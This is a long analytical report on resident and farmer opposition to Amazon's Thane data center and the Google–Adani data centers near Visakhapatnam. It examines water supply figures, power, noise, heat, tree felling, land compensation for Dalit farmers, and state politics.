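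Amazon later published how many trees its permit allowed it to cut down, but that doesn't settle Mhaske's allegation, which is about how many it actually cut. An independent count of the stumps, or a comparison of aerial photographs from before and after the felling, could show who is right. Amazon has planted about nine trees for every one it had permission to fell, but saplings take many years to give as much shade as mature trees. An outside contractor will report on the new trees' health to the city every six months.

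Wake Up Thanekar wrote to Amazon in June and received only a public statement in reply, according to NDTV. Company representatives met residents in July, with the municipal commissioner, Saurabh Rao, present. The residents said the meeting left several questions unanswered, particularly about water, electricity and the combined effects once Amazon had built the second phase.

The group then sent the authorities a five-page document with 22 questions and 10 written submissions. Hindustan Times reports that residents asked whether the required public notices had appeared and whether Amazon had obtained the main water and sewerage approvals before construction began. They also asked for inspection reports and details of emergency plans. Their other demands included a study of how the center's heat would affect nearby homes and Thane Creek, and at least one public information meeting for the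 surrounding neighborhoods.

Residents doubted that the cooling system would work without water, partly because the official figures were so far apart. Amazon had told the state that it needed 125,000 liters of water a day, but the city had agreed to supply 12 million liters of treated sewage, almost a hundred times as much. Amazon says that it applies for water permits using estimates from early designs, which it later improves.

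On July 18, hundreds of people, many from the apartment complexes and others from the villages, formed a human chain outside the site in a silent protest. The demonstrators also made claims that the project papers don't support. *Mass protest erupts over Amazon's data centre plan near Mumbai* (Senjo, 2026) reports a claim that the center would need "unlimited electricity", but the assessment gives a figure of 422 MW. The protesters' central demand, that Amazon move the project, did not depend on such claims. Several said they had no objection to data centers elsewhere.

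Nene wrote to the chief minister, Devendra Fadnavis, asking that the state cabinet review and cancel the permissions for the site's layout. Mhaske asked for an independent expert committee to review every permission, followed by a public hearing. He also wanted a joint meeting of residents, technical experts and elected representatives.

### People who bought homes beside the site

The opposition continued through the summer, and on September 8 hundreds of people, many of them elderly, gathered beside the site again. Some of the people Reuters interviewed had bought their homes only recently. Tushar Shetty, a 46-year-old engineer, bought a flat on the 21st floor about five months before Reuters published its report in October. His window used to overlook greenery but now overlooks bare red earth. He said he would not have bought the flat if he had known about the data center.

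Shetty bought his flat more than three years after the trade press reported Amazon's plan. A careful buyer could perhaps have found out, but developers and brokers were in a much better position to know. The developer Kalpataru, for example, had sold Amazon the land. W.Media reported that Kalpataru's subsidiary expected a data center, although Data Center Dynamics reported that none of the companies had commented.

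Vasudha Shetty, 62, who also bought a flat near the site, said she would move away if the project went ahead. Moving could be expensive if her home loses value. Atul Jadhav, a local property broker, told Reuters that resale prices nearby may be falling because buyers worry about the view and future values. This is one broker's cautious impression, given without sales figures, so it is weak evidence that prices have fallen. It suggests that some buyers now ask about the data center before they commit, which Tushar Shetty had no chance to do.

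Residents also have some support from within the industry. Sharad Agarwal, who runs Sify Infinit Spaces, an Indian company with 14 data centers, said at an industry event in September that he would never build one in a residential area. He believes that a data center near homes might not get enough power and water during a shortage, presumably because the authorities would supply households first, whereas residents worry that the data center would be put first. Both concerns arise because homes and the data center would compete for the same supplies, which is a good reason to keep them apart.

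Amazon's separate grid connection and waterless cooling would reduce that competition, although the center would still share power stations and transmission lines with homes. Neither measure would settle the concerns about noise, heat and the view.

The protests show that opposition is well organized, but not how common it is. Each of the main demonstrations drew hundreds of people, but Lodha Luxuria alone has about 3,000 flats. Many who stayed home may agree with the protesters, while others may not mind the data center or may think protesting is pointless.

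### The parties and the state government

Two opposition parties in Maharashtra, the NCP (SP) and the Shiv Sena (UBT), have made the data center a political issue. Manoj Pradhan, the NCP (SP)'s Thane district president, was among the project's first opponents and took part in the July protest. The Shiv Sena (UBT) emerged when the Shiv Sena split in 2022. Mhaske's faction kept the original name and went into government with the BJP.

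In September, Aaditya Thackeray, a state legislator from the Shiv Sena (UBT), joined the protesters and said that his party would move the project if it returned to power. That promise may do little for people living beside the site. Maharashtra's next state election is not due until late 2029, and Baxtel's *Amazon*, an entry in an industry directory, lists the center as planned for 2027, with expansions through 2028. By the time the party could act, it might have to close a working data center, which would be much harder than stopping one under construction.

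On October 15, Pradhan began putting up posters in the neighborhoods around the site. They showed Amazon's logo with the arrow that runs from the "a" to the "z" extended beyond Thane's city limits, to the words "Out of Thane", according to Free Press Journal (2026). He said he was not against data centers as such, but asked why this one had to be in the middle of a residential area.

On October 22, Thackeray wrote to Fadnavis asking the state to put the project on hold until a new expert committee had reported on the effects of data centers, The Indian Express reports. The state had appointed the committee under Anil Kakodkar, a former head of India's Atomic Energy Commission. Thackeray also wanted local groups to have seats on it, and he asked the government to explain how it approves data centers and what part city governments and citizens have in the decision.

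The committee has three months from its appointment to submit a final report, so the report should be due by late January 2027. A three-month pause in construction would be short compared with the time Amazon has already spent on the project. Without a pause, Amazon could keep building while the committee decides whether such projects need stricter rules, and each new building would make the center more expensive to move.

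The state's leaders have good reasons not to intervene. In August, during the protests, Fadnavis announced that Maharashtra had signed preliminary agreements worth more than $300 billion for data centers. The state expects the Mumbai region to eventually have around 60 percent of India's data center capacity. If Maharashtra forced Amazon to leave the site after the company had paid a record stamp duty and obtained its permits, other investors might hesitate.

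Fadnavis's office, Modi's office and the IT ministry did not respond when Reuters asked for comment. Modi's government has defended data centers in general, describing them online as "the invisible engines powering India's digital life". In November, Fadnavis talked about opposition to several large projects along Maharashtra's coast, where villagers also said that nobody had consulted them. "There could be a communication issue," he said, according to Gaikwad and Shinde in *Battle over the $1 trillion coastal development plan*, and he promised to explain the benefits to people. He wasn't talking about Thane, where a better explanation would not be enough because residents mostly object to the location.

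### How Amazon has handled the protests

Amazon has mainly responded by disputing the residents' claims. On the day of the July protest, it released a list of "myth-busters" about water, power and trees. It also publicized its local charitable work, which includes science and technology education for 900 students at nine schools, meals for more than 2,000 students and $1.2 million to clean up Thane Creek. These programs may do a lot of good, but they don't address the demand to move the data center, and they don't necessarily benefit the people who live beside it.

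The protests have apparently caused little alarm within Amazon. A person familiar with the company's planning told Reuters that government officials expected the protests to pass, and that Amazon was preparing a community outreach plan to address concerns about noise, water and power. "For now there is no other option but to live with protests," the person said. This account comes from one unnamed source, and its report of what officials told the company is secondhand. But it is consistent with Amazon's public response, in which the company has defended the project in detail and has not offered to change the site.

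Outreach at this stage can also achieve less than it could have earlier. Residents first wrote to Amazon in June, and in October the company was still drawing up its plans, so it could still agree to independent noise measurements, limits on generator testing or more distance between the homes and the noisiest equipment. But it could have discussed the location most easily before it bought the land in 2022.

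When Amazon paused its plans for three data centers in Virginia, it said it wanted more time for community engagement. Residents in Thane say they never got that chance. The cases are not fully comparable, because the Virginia project was still a proposal, while in Thane Amazon already has clearance and has begun preparing the site. Still, the Virginia pause shows that Amazon can delay a project to talk to residents when it considers this worthwhile. It has less reason to do so in Thane if Indian officials are telling it that the protests will fade.

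### The tree case and the November protest

A court case about a different project could give the residents another argument. In November 2026 the Bombay High Court questioned why Thane had not properly set up a Tree Authority, which must approve large fellings, according to Free Press Journal's *Bombay High Court’s Tree Authority Directive Welcomed By Citizens, Activists* (2026). The court gave the city three weeks to do so. Rohit Joshi, an environmental activist and lawyer, brought the case over permits to fell or move 3,132 trees for a metro line, part of which runs to Balkum. He argued that without a proper authority, the municipal commissioner can approve the felling of only up to 25 trees.

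Amazon's permit covers 239 trees. The case concerns the metro's permits, not Amazon's, and the judges have not yet ruled on them. But if the commissioner approved Amazon's felling in the same way, and the court accepts Joshi's argument, residents could challenge Amazon's permit even if the company cut down exactly as many trees as it allowed. Such a ruling would come too late to save the trees, but it could lead to penalties or more replanting, and it would weaken Amazon's claim that all its tree work was legal. The next hearing is on December 21.

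According to the Amazon India Workers Union, 31 organizations joined a protest in Thane against Amazon and data centers on November 27. The union coordinated demonstrations in 25 Indian cities that day as part of Make Amazon Pay, an international campaign now in its seventh year. *Amazon workers protest over low wages, short-term contracts in 25 cities* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that warehouse workers elsewhere demanded better pay and more secure jobs. The union's president also called for rules on Amazon's control of data.

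The Thane campaign has gained allies well beyond the neighborhood, but their goals differ. Wake Up Thanekar wants Amazon to build its data center somewhere else. The union wants Amazon to change how it treats its workers and handles data, which moving the center to an industrial zone would not achieve.

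## Thane: the dispute over water, power, noise and heat

Most of the arguments about the Thane data center depend on how Amazon will cool it. Evaporative cooling would add to demand on the city's water supply, while cooling with air alone would release more warm air and probably make more noise. Amazon says it will use no water for cooling, but the city has described a water supply that would suit a center with evaporative cooling.

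### 12 million liters or 10,000

Dhole, a deputy city engineer, told Hindustan Times in August 2026 that the data center would receive 12 million liters of treated sewage a day. Amazon told the newspaper that its approved water permit was for 10,000 liters a day.

The two figures describe different kinds of water, which explains some of the gap. The permit covers water for staff drinking and restrooms. Amazon also expects to use 115,000 liters of treated sewage a day for landscaping, but the city's figure is still about 100 times that amount.

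Amazon's figures are plausible for a center that doesn't evaporate water. Indian planners usually allow about 45 liters a day for an office worker, so 10,000 liters would supply about 220 people. The landscaping water could cover about 7 acres to a depth of 4 mm a day, roughly what a garden needs in dry weather. The city's figure of 12 million liters would water about 740 acres at that rate, so it can't be for landscaping, because the whole site is only 54 acres.

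The figure of 12 million liters a day (MLD) fits an evaporative cooling system, which as a rule of thumb uses 36,000 to 48,000 liters a day per megawatt. At that rate, 12 MLD could cool 250 to 330 MW. The center would draw 422 MW at full load, and usually less, so an engineer planning evaporative cooling for this site might well have reserved about 12 MLD.

The figure most likely comes from an early design that Amazon has since changed. Amazon does plan to cool some of its newest centers around Mumbai and Hyderabad with recycled sewage, though it doesn't name them. But the city engineer was still using the higher figure a year after Amazon gave the state its lower one in August 2025. Either the city had not updated its plans, or it still expects to supply the water, perhaps for the second phase.

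Someone could also have misplaced a decimal point, since Amazon's total of 125,000 liters is 0.125 million liters. The Indian Express made a similar mistake when it gave the landscaping water as 115 MLD instead of 115,000 liters. But it would be quite a coincidence if a mistake had produced a figure close to the amount of water needed to cool the center.

Descriptions of the cooling equipment also differ. Amazon says on its website that the heat will leave through "air handling systems". Hindustan Times reported the company as saying "cooling towers or air-handling systems", and cooling towers normally evaporate water. According to a summary in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *India* (2026), India Today reported that the center would use air-cooled chillers, which don't evaporate water. The last description is the most specific and matches Amazon's existing centers in India, so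 it is probably right. Amazon could settle this by stating whether any equipment in either phase will be able to evaporate water.

Amazon's plans for a 473 MW center near Taloja, also in the Mumbai region, are of little help in estimating water use. The center will probably use evaporative cooling and produce 8,000 liters of mineral-rich wastewater, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon seeks environment nod to establish data centre near Taloja*. If that is a daily figure, and the operator flushes the water when its minerals reach five times their original concentration, the center would evaporate only about 32,000 liters a day, enough to remove less than 1 MW of heat. Either evaporation will do very little of the cooling at Taloja, or the wastewater figure is incomplete.

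### Whether recycled sewage leaves less for residents

Thane supplies about 600 MLD of water and can treat about 300 MLD of sewage. City officials told The Indian Express that the data center's water would come from sewage plants at Kolshet and Majiwada and would not reduce the drinking water supply. Jitendra Awhad's comparison of the 12 MLD with the city's drinking water shortage is therefore misleading.

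In January 2025 Thane was treating 241 million litres of sewage a day and reusing only 5 percent of it, according to LatestLY's *Thane Civic Body Unveils Plan to Increase Reuse of Recycled Water*. The data center alone would receive as much recycled water as the whole city was reusing then, about 12 million litres a day.

The city wants to use more of its treated sewage for gardens, toilets, construction and washing roads. Replacing 12 MLD of drinking water in these uses would offset nearly 40 percent of the shortage. But that would probably take a lot of new piping, and until the city builds it, most of the treated sewage will go unused whether or not Amazon takes a share.

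Thane could help pay for the pipes by selling the treated water. Neighboring Navi Mumbai proposes to charge one data center operator Rs 22 per 1,000 liters, according to Hindustan Times' *NMMC eyes ₹200 cr annual revenue from supply of treated water*. At that price, 12 MLD would earn Thane about Rs 9.6 crore (roughly $1 million) a year.

A data center that relied on recycled sewage would need a backup in case a treatment plant failed. Pradip Kalbar, an environmental engineer at IIT Bombay, told The Indian Express that data centers need clean water, so ordinary treated sewage may need further treatment. In April 2026 Thane's mayor found that a plant at Kopri, designed to treat 5 million litres a day to a higher standard, was not running at full capacity, according to Free Press Journal's *Thane Mayor Sharmila Pimpolkar Slams Officials Over Kopri Sewage Plant Lapses*.

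The state government opposes using drinking water to cool data centers. But a Mumbai official told The Indian Express that data centers there receive industrial water from the same lakes that supply the city's drinking water. Thane's residents therefore have reason to ask what the backup water source would be.

Water was already scarce when the campaign began. In June 2026, with the monsoon late, Mumbai's reservoirs were down to 10 percent of capacity, and the city cut supplies to industry and businesses by 20 percent, according to National Herald's *Amazon data centre faces opposition as Maharashtra's water worries deepen*. Thane has little water of its own and asked Mumbai twice in 2026 for more. Sadhana Pradhan, one of the campaign's leaders, told Hindustan Times that "half of Thane is living on tanker water". The official shortage is only about 5 percent of what Thane needs, so she is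 probably exaggerating, although some neighborhoods may get much less piped water than others.

If Amazon keeps to its permit, its use of drinking water will barely affect the shortage, because 10,000 liters a day is about one tanker truck. Amazon's claim to be "water positive" in India, based on returning 120 percent of the water it says it used there in 2025, is less relevant because it counts projects in several states. These may do a lot of good where they are, but they don't necessarily bring any water to Thane.

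### 422 megawatts

The state-owned distribution company, MSEDCL, will supply the center's 422 MW, according to the environmental impact assessment. Amazon says it will not use the local distribution network. These statements can both be true, because MSEDCL can sell electricity that arrives over the high-voltage transmission grid.

Dayanand Nene, one of the campaign's organizers, said that Thane already has frequent power cuts in summer and that the center would make them worse. The center will bypass the neighborhood grid, so it could worsen the cuts only if they come from a shortage of power or too little capacity on the lines into the region.

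At full load all year, the center would use about 3.7 million megawatt-hours of electricity. Amazon says that its 53 solar and wind projects in India generate over 4 million megawatt-hours, enough for 1.3 million homes. The Thane center alone could use about 90 percent of that amount, or as much as 1.2 million homes use. Amazon would need more projects to match the electricity use of all its Indian centers with clean energy, even if it matched only the annual totals.

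Adani's coal plant north of Mumbai and a Tata plant in the city were due to close, but officials reversed the decision in late 2023 after Tata argued that electricity demand was rising too fast. SourceMaterial's investigation *'Dirty Energy Empire'* identified data centers as the biggest single factor in the city's continued dependence on fossil fuels. The Thane center was not yet running at the time, but it will add to the demand when it opens.

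Amazon says it has established its "very own" substation, which suggests that the company paid for it. In its statement, Amazon doesn't give the cost or say who would pay to strengthen the shared lines farther up the grid.

### Noise at 40 meters

India's Noise Pollution Rules of 2000, which Amazon promises to follow, set different limits for different kinds of area. The limits are average decibel levels, adjusted for how sensitive human hearing is to each frequency.

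| Type of area | Day (6 a.m. to 10 p.m.) | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial | 75 | 70 |
| Commercial | 65 | 55 |
| Residential | 55 | 45 |
| Silence zone | 50 | 40 |

State governments can declare silence zones within 100 meters of hospitals, schools and courts. The night-time noise limit is 25 decibels higher in areas classified as industrial than in residential areas, and an increase of 10 decibels sounds roughly twice as loud. The Thane site used to be a chemical works, so residents should find out which limits will apply at their homes.

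The night limit is harder to meet because the center will run around the clock. Amazon's statement doesn't include an estimate of the noise at the nearest homes. Anuradha Rode, who lives next to the site, says they are 40 meters away.

In the open, noise from a small source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. Suppose one cooling unit measures 65 decibels at 10 meters. At 40 meters it would measure 53, which is too loud for a residential area at night. Ten such units side by side would measure 63 at that distance. Their noise would fall to 45 decibels only at about 320 meters, so to reach that level at 40 meters, Amazon would have to cut 18 decibels in other ways.

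These figures are only illustrative, but they show why the design matters. A center of this size would probably need hundreds of cooling units, though many would be farther away or behind other buildings. Amazon says it will use sound-dampening materials, place equipment carefully, and add enclosures and mufflers where needed. Together, such measures can reduce noise by 18 decibels or more.

Noise barriers may work less well for people on upper floors, because a wall on the ground blocks noise only for people who can't see over it. The data center buildings could be 42 meters high, and a flat on the 21st floor is around 60 meters up. If Amazon puts cooling equipment on the roofs, people in such flats could look straight down on it, and the barriers would have to account for that.

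The center could also disturb people while staying within the noise limits. Free Press Journal reported that residents fear a low-frequency hum. The standard decibel measurement gives less weight to low notes, so a hum at 100 hertz registers 19 decibels lower than an equally strong tone at 1,000 hertz. Walls and closed windows also block low notes less well than high ones. AWS says it tries to reduce both low-frequency noise and steady tones at its data centers, but Amazon didn't mention either in its statement about Thane.

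There is less evidence about what such a hum does to people. An October article in Hindustan Times reported that people living near data centers elsewhere have complained that it disturbs their sleep and makes them anxious, but also noted that research on the effects of data centers is limited. The complaints are a good reason to measure low-frequency noise in Thane, though they don't show how many people would notice it or how badly it would affect them.

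### 193 diesel generators

Rode also worries that all 193 backup generators would run at once in a power cut, which could happen if the center lost its grid connection at full load. Dividing 422 MW by 193 gives about 2.2 MW each, a common size for large diesel generators, so few may be spares. Together they would burn around 105,000 liters of diesel an hour, at about a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour.

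Such an event should be rare, because the high-voltage grid fails much less often than neighborhood cables and transformers. So the generators wouldn't start every time the residents lost power. But in October 2020 a grid failure blacked out Mumbai and Thane for hours.

For most of the year, residents would notice the generator tests more. Amazon says the 193 generators will mostly run for "brief mid-day tests". But if Amazon ran each one for half an hour a month, one at a time, a generator would be running for more than three hours a day on average. Testing several together would take less time but make more noise. Amazon's statement doesn't give the length or frequency of the tests.

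Diesel exhaust contains nitrogen oxides and fine particles, which can make asthma worse. AWS says it voluntarily invests in technology that reduces its generators' emissions well below the required levels. For Thane, Amazon has said only that running the generators rarely will limit the pollution. Residents could reasonably ask whether all 193 generators will have that technology, and how high the exhaust pipes will be, since pipes that clear the data center's roof may still be level with people's windows.

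### Heat and trees

Rode expects the center's heat to significantly raise temperatures in the area. Amazon says the heat will dissipate "without affecting the air temperature in nearby communities". Both claims are probably too strong.

At full load the center would release 422 MW of heat from 54 acres, or about 1,900 watts per square meter, around nine times the average sunlight on the same land. The warming depends on how much air the heat mixes into. If a breeze of 3 meters per second crossed the site, which is about 470 meters wide, and all the heat mixed evenly into the lowest 100 meters of air, the air leaving the site would be about 2.6 °C warmer than the air arriving. If the heat mixed into the lowest 300 meters, the difference would be 0.9 °C.

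This calculation is crude. Warm exhaust rises, which would reduce the warming at street level but could increase it in the towers next door. The warming would be smaller when the center runs below full load, as it often will, or when the wind is stronger. It could be greater on a still night. Farther away, the exhaust would mix with much more air, so most of Thane would probably notice little or nothing. The flats beside the site could become measurably hotter, and Amazon has not published a calculation showing otherwise.

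Amazon's decision to cool without water addresses residents' concern about water but makes the heat problem somewhat worse. Evaporating 12 million liters a day would carry off up to 330 MW of heat as vapor, which makes the air more humid but warms it much less. Without evaporation, nearly all the heat warms the air.

A satellite image showing a hot site would not prove that the computers' exhaust had warmed the neighbors' homes. Satellites measure the temperature of roofs and the ground, which in sunshine can be much hotter than the air. Replacing greenery with bare soil, concrete and roofs also makes the surface hotter, even before anyone switches on a computer. Proving that the exhaust had warmed the homes would take thermometers upwind and downwind of the site, at street level and at the height of the upper flats.

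The loss of trees could also make the area hotter. Amazon says it has planted 2,209 new trees. That is about 41 per acre across the whole site, and more on the land without buildings, so the trees may have little room to grow. Amazon's report gives their locations. If the city published it, residents could check how many trees there are and how many survive.

### Documents and measurements that could settle the dispute

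The water supply agreement, which residents have requested, would be the most useful document because it could show whether the city has committed to supplying 12 MLD, what the water is for and what happens if the treatment plants fail. A final list of cooling equipment would show whether the center can cool by evaporating water. If Amazon published the noise levels it expects at the nearest flats, including at low frequencies and on upper floors, an independent engineer could check them.

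The state's expert committee could ask for all of this. Its 17 members are to examine heat emissions, noise, water and electricity, and to recommend other cooling technologies, according to The Indian Express. But the committee is studying data centers in general, so it may not look closely at this one.

Someone would need to record noise and air temperature at the nearest homes, preferably for a full year, before the first buildings start running, which could be as early as 2027. Traffic already makes much of urban India louder than the legal limits, so a reading taken only after the center opens won't show how much of the noise comes from Amazon's buildings. A later temperature reading would have the same problem, because temperature varies by several degrees from day to day.

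## Visakhapatnam: Google's data centers, the land and the water supply

The government of Andhra Pradesh assembled the land for Google's project around Visakhapatnam, a port city of 2.5 million people, whereas Amazon bought the site for its smaller Thane project from a property developer. Some of the Visakhapatnam land was farmland that the state had given to landless families in the 1970s. The project's opponents therefore include farmers who have lost their fields as well as city residents who worry about water.

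### The project and its three sites

Google and the state signed their agreement on October 14, 2025. The $15 billion plan covers the data centers, energy projects and undersea cables. AdaniConneX, part of the Adani group, is developing the sites with Google, and the telecom company Airtel is supporting the cable and energy work. Chief Minister N. Chandrababu Naidu, an ally of Modi, laid the foundation stone on April 28, 2026.

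Published figures for the size of the sites differ mainly because the state changed the land allotment twice. The Week's *Google's Raiden Infotech to get Rs 22 000 cr as incentives* (2025) gives the acreages from the original order. The state raised the total in February 2026, according to NewsDrum's *Andhra govt boosts land allotment for Google AI data centers*. It later reduced the Rambilli site after checking the land, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AP Government Okays Lease of Land in Vizag for Adani Hyperscale* (2026), which cites an order of August 20.

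| Site | October 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarluvada, 30 km north of the city | 200 acres | 266.6 | 266.6 |
| Adavivaram-Mudasarlova, on the city's edge | 120 acres | 160 | 160 |
| Rambilli, on the coast to the south | 160 acres | 174.8 | 159.8 |
| Total | 480 acres | 601.4 | 586.4 |

The August order also approved a lease of 5.84 acres of city land at Adavivaram-Mudasarlova, which brings the total to about 592 acres.

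The project also seems to have outgrown its advertised capacity of 1 GW. Adani's applications for Tarluvada and Rambilli each describe a 1 GW data center, and together the two sites would need 1,626 MW of power, according to The News Minute's *Vizag Google Adani AI data centre*. The developer's papers for Adavivaram add 512 MW, as quoted in *Adavivaram data center SEAC has no jurisdiction*, a letter of objection from the civil rights group Human Rights Forum. The three sites would therefore need about 2.1 GW, enough for about 1.5 GW of computers even if cooling and other overheads added 40 percent to the computers' demand, as at Amazon's centers in Mumbai. *The Looming Energy and Water Burden of India's Data Centres* (Rajshekhar, 2026) puts the three sites at 2.5 GW.

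### How the state took back farmland at Tarluvada

Tarluvada had about 2,600 people at the 2011 census, most of them farmers and farm laborers. BehanBox's *The Data Center Has Taken Everything* includes accounts from two Dalit women who farmed there, Relli Ramakrishna and Pyla Kondamma. Dalits belong to castes that other Hindus once treated as untouchable, and few in Indian villages own land. In the 1970s the government gave about 50 landless Dalit families in Tarluvada two acres each. Ramakrishna says the families spent nearly a decade clearing rocks and undergrowth before they could farm the land. Kondamma's family later earned about Rs 80,000 (roughly $900) a year per acre from cashews, mangoes and vegetables.

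The families held the land under a conditional title called a D-patta. A 1977 state law banned them from selling it, according to BehanBox's *Distributing Land Like Candy* (2026). The ban protected poor families from losing their land to richer buyers, but it also left them with no ordinary market price to cite when the state wanted the land back.

In mid-2025, officials offered to survey the plots and correct the titles, as farmers had been requesting for decades. Both women say the officials told them only later that a company wanted the land. Ramakrishna recalls one official saying that it was government land and the state could reclaim it whenever necessary. She says officials warned families that if they refused the compensation, they would lose the land and get nothing. Fifteen of the 50 families gave in early, and the rest eventually followed.

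The farmers had asked officials to take about 100 vacant acres and leave their 200 alone. These numbers fit the breakdown in The Federal's *Why a nondescript village in Andhra is pinning its hopes*. Of the 308 acres the state first identified, 111 were D-patta land, 89 were occupied without title, and 102 were vacant. The widely reported figure of 200 acres of Dalit land probably combines the first two categories, so some of it may belong to, or have supported, non-Dalit families. The vacant land was far too small for the 266.6-acre site.

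### What the farmers received

Accounts of the price vary. Deccan Chronicle's *AP Government Starts Paying Farmers Providing Land for Google Data Centre* reports that the local state legislator, Ganta Srinivasa Rao, announced an increase from Rs 17 lakh to Rs 20 lakh (about $23,000), presumably per acre, and from Rs 8.5 lakh to Rs 10 lakh for people without title. But Kondamma says the farmers negotiated Rs 50 lakh an acre, and a former village official who supports the project gave The Federal the same figure. Kondamma says the state then cut the cash to Rs 40 lakh and offered a fifth of an acre for each acre it took. It also promised each household a contract job and a shop in a new complex. The Rs 20 lakh may have been an earlier offer or only part of the package.

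Almost eight months after giving up the land, the women said they had received only part of the cash and nothing else. Kondamma's family farmed two acres, but its title covered 1.8 and the new survey recorded only 1.6. Ramakrishna's family gave up four acres and had received compensation for two.

Rs 40 lakh is 50 times what Kondamma's family earned from an acre in a year. At 6 percent interest, it would earn three times as much a year as the acre did. But Kondamma says a family typically has to divide the money among five or six children, leaving each too little to buy land. She can now find only wage work, at around Rs 300 a day.

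E.A.S. Sarma, a former head of India's power ministry who campaigns against the project, calculated that farmers received less than a fifth of their land's market value, according to Arab News' *Local fears mount as construction begins on Google's India AI hub* (2026). The village head said brokers had offered Rs 1.15 crore an acre. Rs 20 lakh would be about a sixth of that, which fits Sarma's estimate, but Rs 40 lakh would be about a third. The brokers' offers may not reflect the land's value, because Rao called them false promises and Google's arrival had pushed up local prices.

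Many people in Tarluvada welcomed the project. One farmer who gave up 11 acres told The Federal that everyone would benefit, including milkmen and small shops, but he wanted villagers to get the first jobs. The village head, who belongs to Naidu's party, said that all but four or five farmers were willing to give up their land, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Land acquisition for Google picks up in Tarluwada*. That may be true, but their willingness is weaker evidence of support if they expected to lose the land anyway.

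Naidu defended the state's treatment of the farmers, saying the government doesn't normally raise compensation after announcing it but did so here at their request, according to The Business Standard's *Giant data centre over land belonging to Dalits sparking protests*. He also accused people of obstructing the project on behalf of politicians, and expressed concern that a court case over the land reportedly included a dead farmer's name. Some farmers separately complained that someone had filed cases in their names without telling them.

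India's 2013 land acquisition law normally requires a study of the social effects and the consent of 70 to 80 percent of affected families. BehanBox reports that Andhra Pradesh exempted projects in industrial corridors from both requirements, and that researchers have found no social impact study for any data center now planned or under construction in India.

Farmers could still seek more money in court. If they win, the August order caps the Adani companies' contribution at 10 percent of the price those companies paid for the land. The state would presumably have to pay the rest.

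### The temple's 160 acres

The Adavivaram-Mudasarlova site belongs to the Simhachalam temple, a major Hindu shrine on a hill above the city. BehanBox reports that the land passed from the state's Endowments Department to its industrial land agency, APIIC, and then to Adani's project company within weeks. Opponents have challenged the use of temple land in court.

The state says the temple still owns the land. It told the High Court that the temple had leased the land to APIIC for about Rs 26 crore (almost $3 million) a year, according to Outlook Business' *Andhra HC seeks clarity on clearances for Google-Adani's $15 bn data centre*. The August order partly supports this account because it refers to an existing lease between APIIC and the Adani company.

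The temple seems to have a much better deal than the farmers. Its rent is about Rs 16 lakh per acre a year, so in two and a half years it would receive as much per acre as the cash payment Kondamma says farmers were due. Land on the edge of the city is worth more than farmland 30 km away, but the temple also keeps its land.

The deal's long-term value depends on how long the lease runs and how fast the rent rises. The rent on the neighboring city land will rise by 5 percent every five years. If the temple's rent rises at that rate and prices rise by 4 percent a year, the rent will lose more than half its purchasing power in 30 years. Rajendra Singh, a conservationist known as the "Waterman of India", asked the government in November to publish the lease, according to The New Indian Express.

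### A city that already rations water

Visakhapatnam needs 480 million liters of water a day but receives 410, according to government figures in a Reuters report carried by Tuoi Tre News' *Google's $15 billion India data centre project battles water, wildlife concerns* (2026). Rationing is common. The broadcaster CNA reported in September that some neighborhoods in the Madhurawada area got tap water only once every two or three days and depended on private suppliers, according to Báo Mới's *Ấn Độ tìm lời giải bài toán nước*. Rainfall had been low, and some wells were running dry.

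G.V. Pallam Raju, the city's superintending engineer for water supply, told Hindustan Times that the data centers had so far requested less than 1 percent of the current supply. In the environmental papers, Adani's companies asked for 501,000 liters a day for Tarluvada and Rambilli and 307,000 for Adavivaram, a total of 0.8 MLD, or about 0.2 percent of what the city receives. However, the papers list the state's rural water department as the supplier. If that is still the plan, nearby villagers have more reason than city residents to ask where the water will come from.

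These amounts are far too small for evaporative cooling. By the rule of thumb, 1 GW of capacity would need more than a tenth of the city's present water supply. Human Rights Forum called the Adavivaram figure implausible for a 512 MW center and pointed out that the papers describe no cooling system.

Google has since said it will use "advanced air cooling", which makes the figure plausible. Amazon's Thane center, which will also cool without water, would use even less per megawatt. But the missing description matters because Google's promise would be easier to enforce if the environmental clearance limited the water used for cooling.

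As in Thane, air cooling uses extra electricity. If the increase is as large as Amazon's figures for Mumbai suggest, a site with 1 GW of computers would draw about 110 MW more. Google plans to use quieter fans, noise barriers and landscaping to limit noise. A state official said there would be no noise impact on nearby communities, which is a strong claim about hundreds of megawatts of air-cooled computers.

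Air cooling also doesn't address fears about the Mudasarlova reservoir, which once supplied much of the city's drinking water. The reservoir, about 120 meters from the Adavivaram site, has nearly dried up. Sarma told a public meeting that construction could block streams that feed it, according to The News Minute's *At Vizag people's convention on AI data centres*. Google says it is preserving natural drainage and controlling erosion. Measuring the streams before and after construction would show whether this works.

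### Why the state still expects to need 3.5 TMC

On November 13, 2026, Naidu said that more than 6 GW of planned data centers around Visakhapatnam would need about 3.5 TMC of water, according to Jacob's *Water shortage won't hinder Visakhapatnam data centre growth*. The total includes projects by Google, Reliance and other companies. Naidu's IT minister, Nara Lokesh, had given lower figures. In June he said 6.5 GW would need 1 TMC a year, according to The News Minute's *Nara Lokesh defends data centres, says can't compare US and India*. In August he told the state assembly it would be around 3 TMC, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Misinformation Being Spread On Vizag Data Centres* (2026).

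| Estimate | Capacity | TMC a year | TMC per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lokesh, June | 6.5 GW | 1 | 0.15 |
| Lokesh, August | 6.5 GW | 3 | 0.46 |
| State information director, if all centers use water cooling | 6.5 GW | 3.25 | 0.50 |
| Naidu, November | over 6 GW | 3.5 | up to 0.58 |
| Rule of thumb, evaporation only | 6 GW | 2.8 | 0.46 |
| Rule of thumb, with flushing | 6 GW | 3.5–3.7 | 0.58–0.62 |

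Naidu's figure is almost exactly what 6 GW of data centers would need if they all ran at full load and used evaporative cooling. That seems to contradict Google's plan to cool with air, but K.S. Viswanathan, the state's information director, told The News Minute that the total would fall from 3.25 TMC to about 2 TMC because Google would use air cooling and Reliance would build a desalination plant. At his rate of half a TMC per gigawatt, the reduction corresponds to 2.5 GW, which matches 1 GW for Google plus the 1.5 GW that Mongabay India's *India bets on data centres even as water energy use concerns mount* (2026) gives for Reliance.

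So Naidu was probably quoting the amount needed if nobody switched to air cooling or seawater, and his figure isn't evidence that Google has changed its mind. It does suggest the state expects most of the other companies to use evaporative cooling. Even the lower estimate of 2 TMC a year is about 155 MLD, more than a third of what the city receives today.

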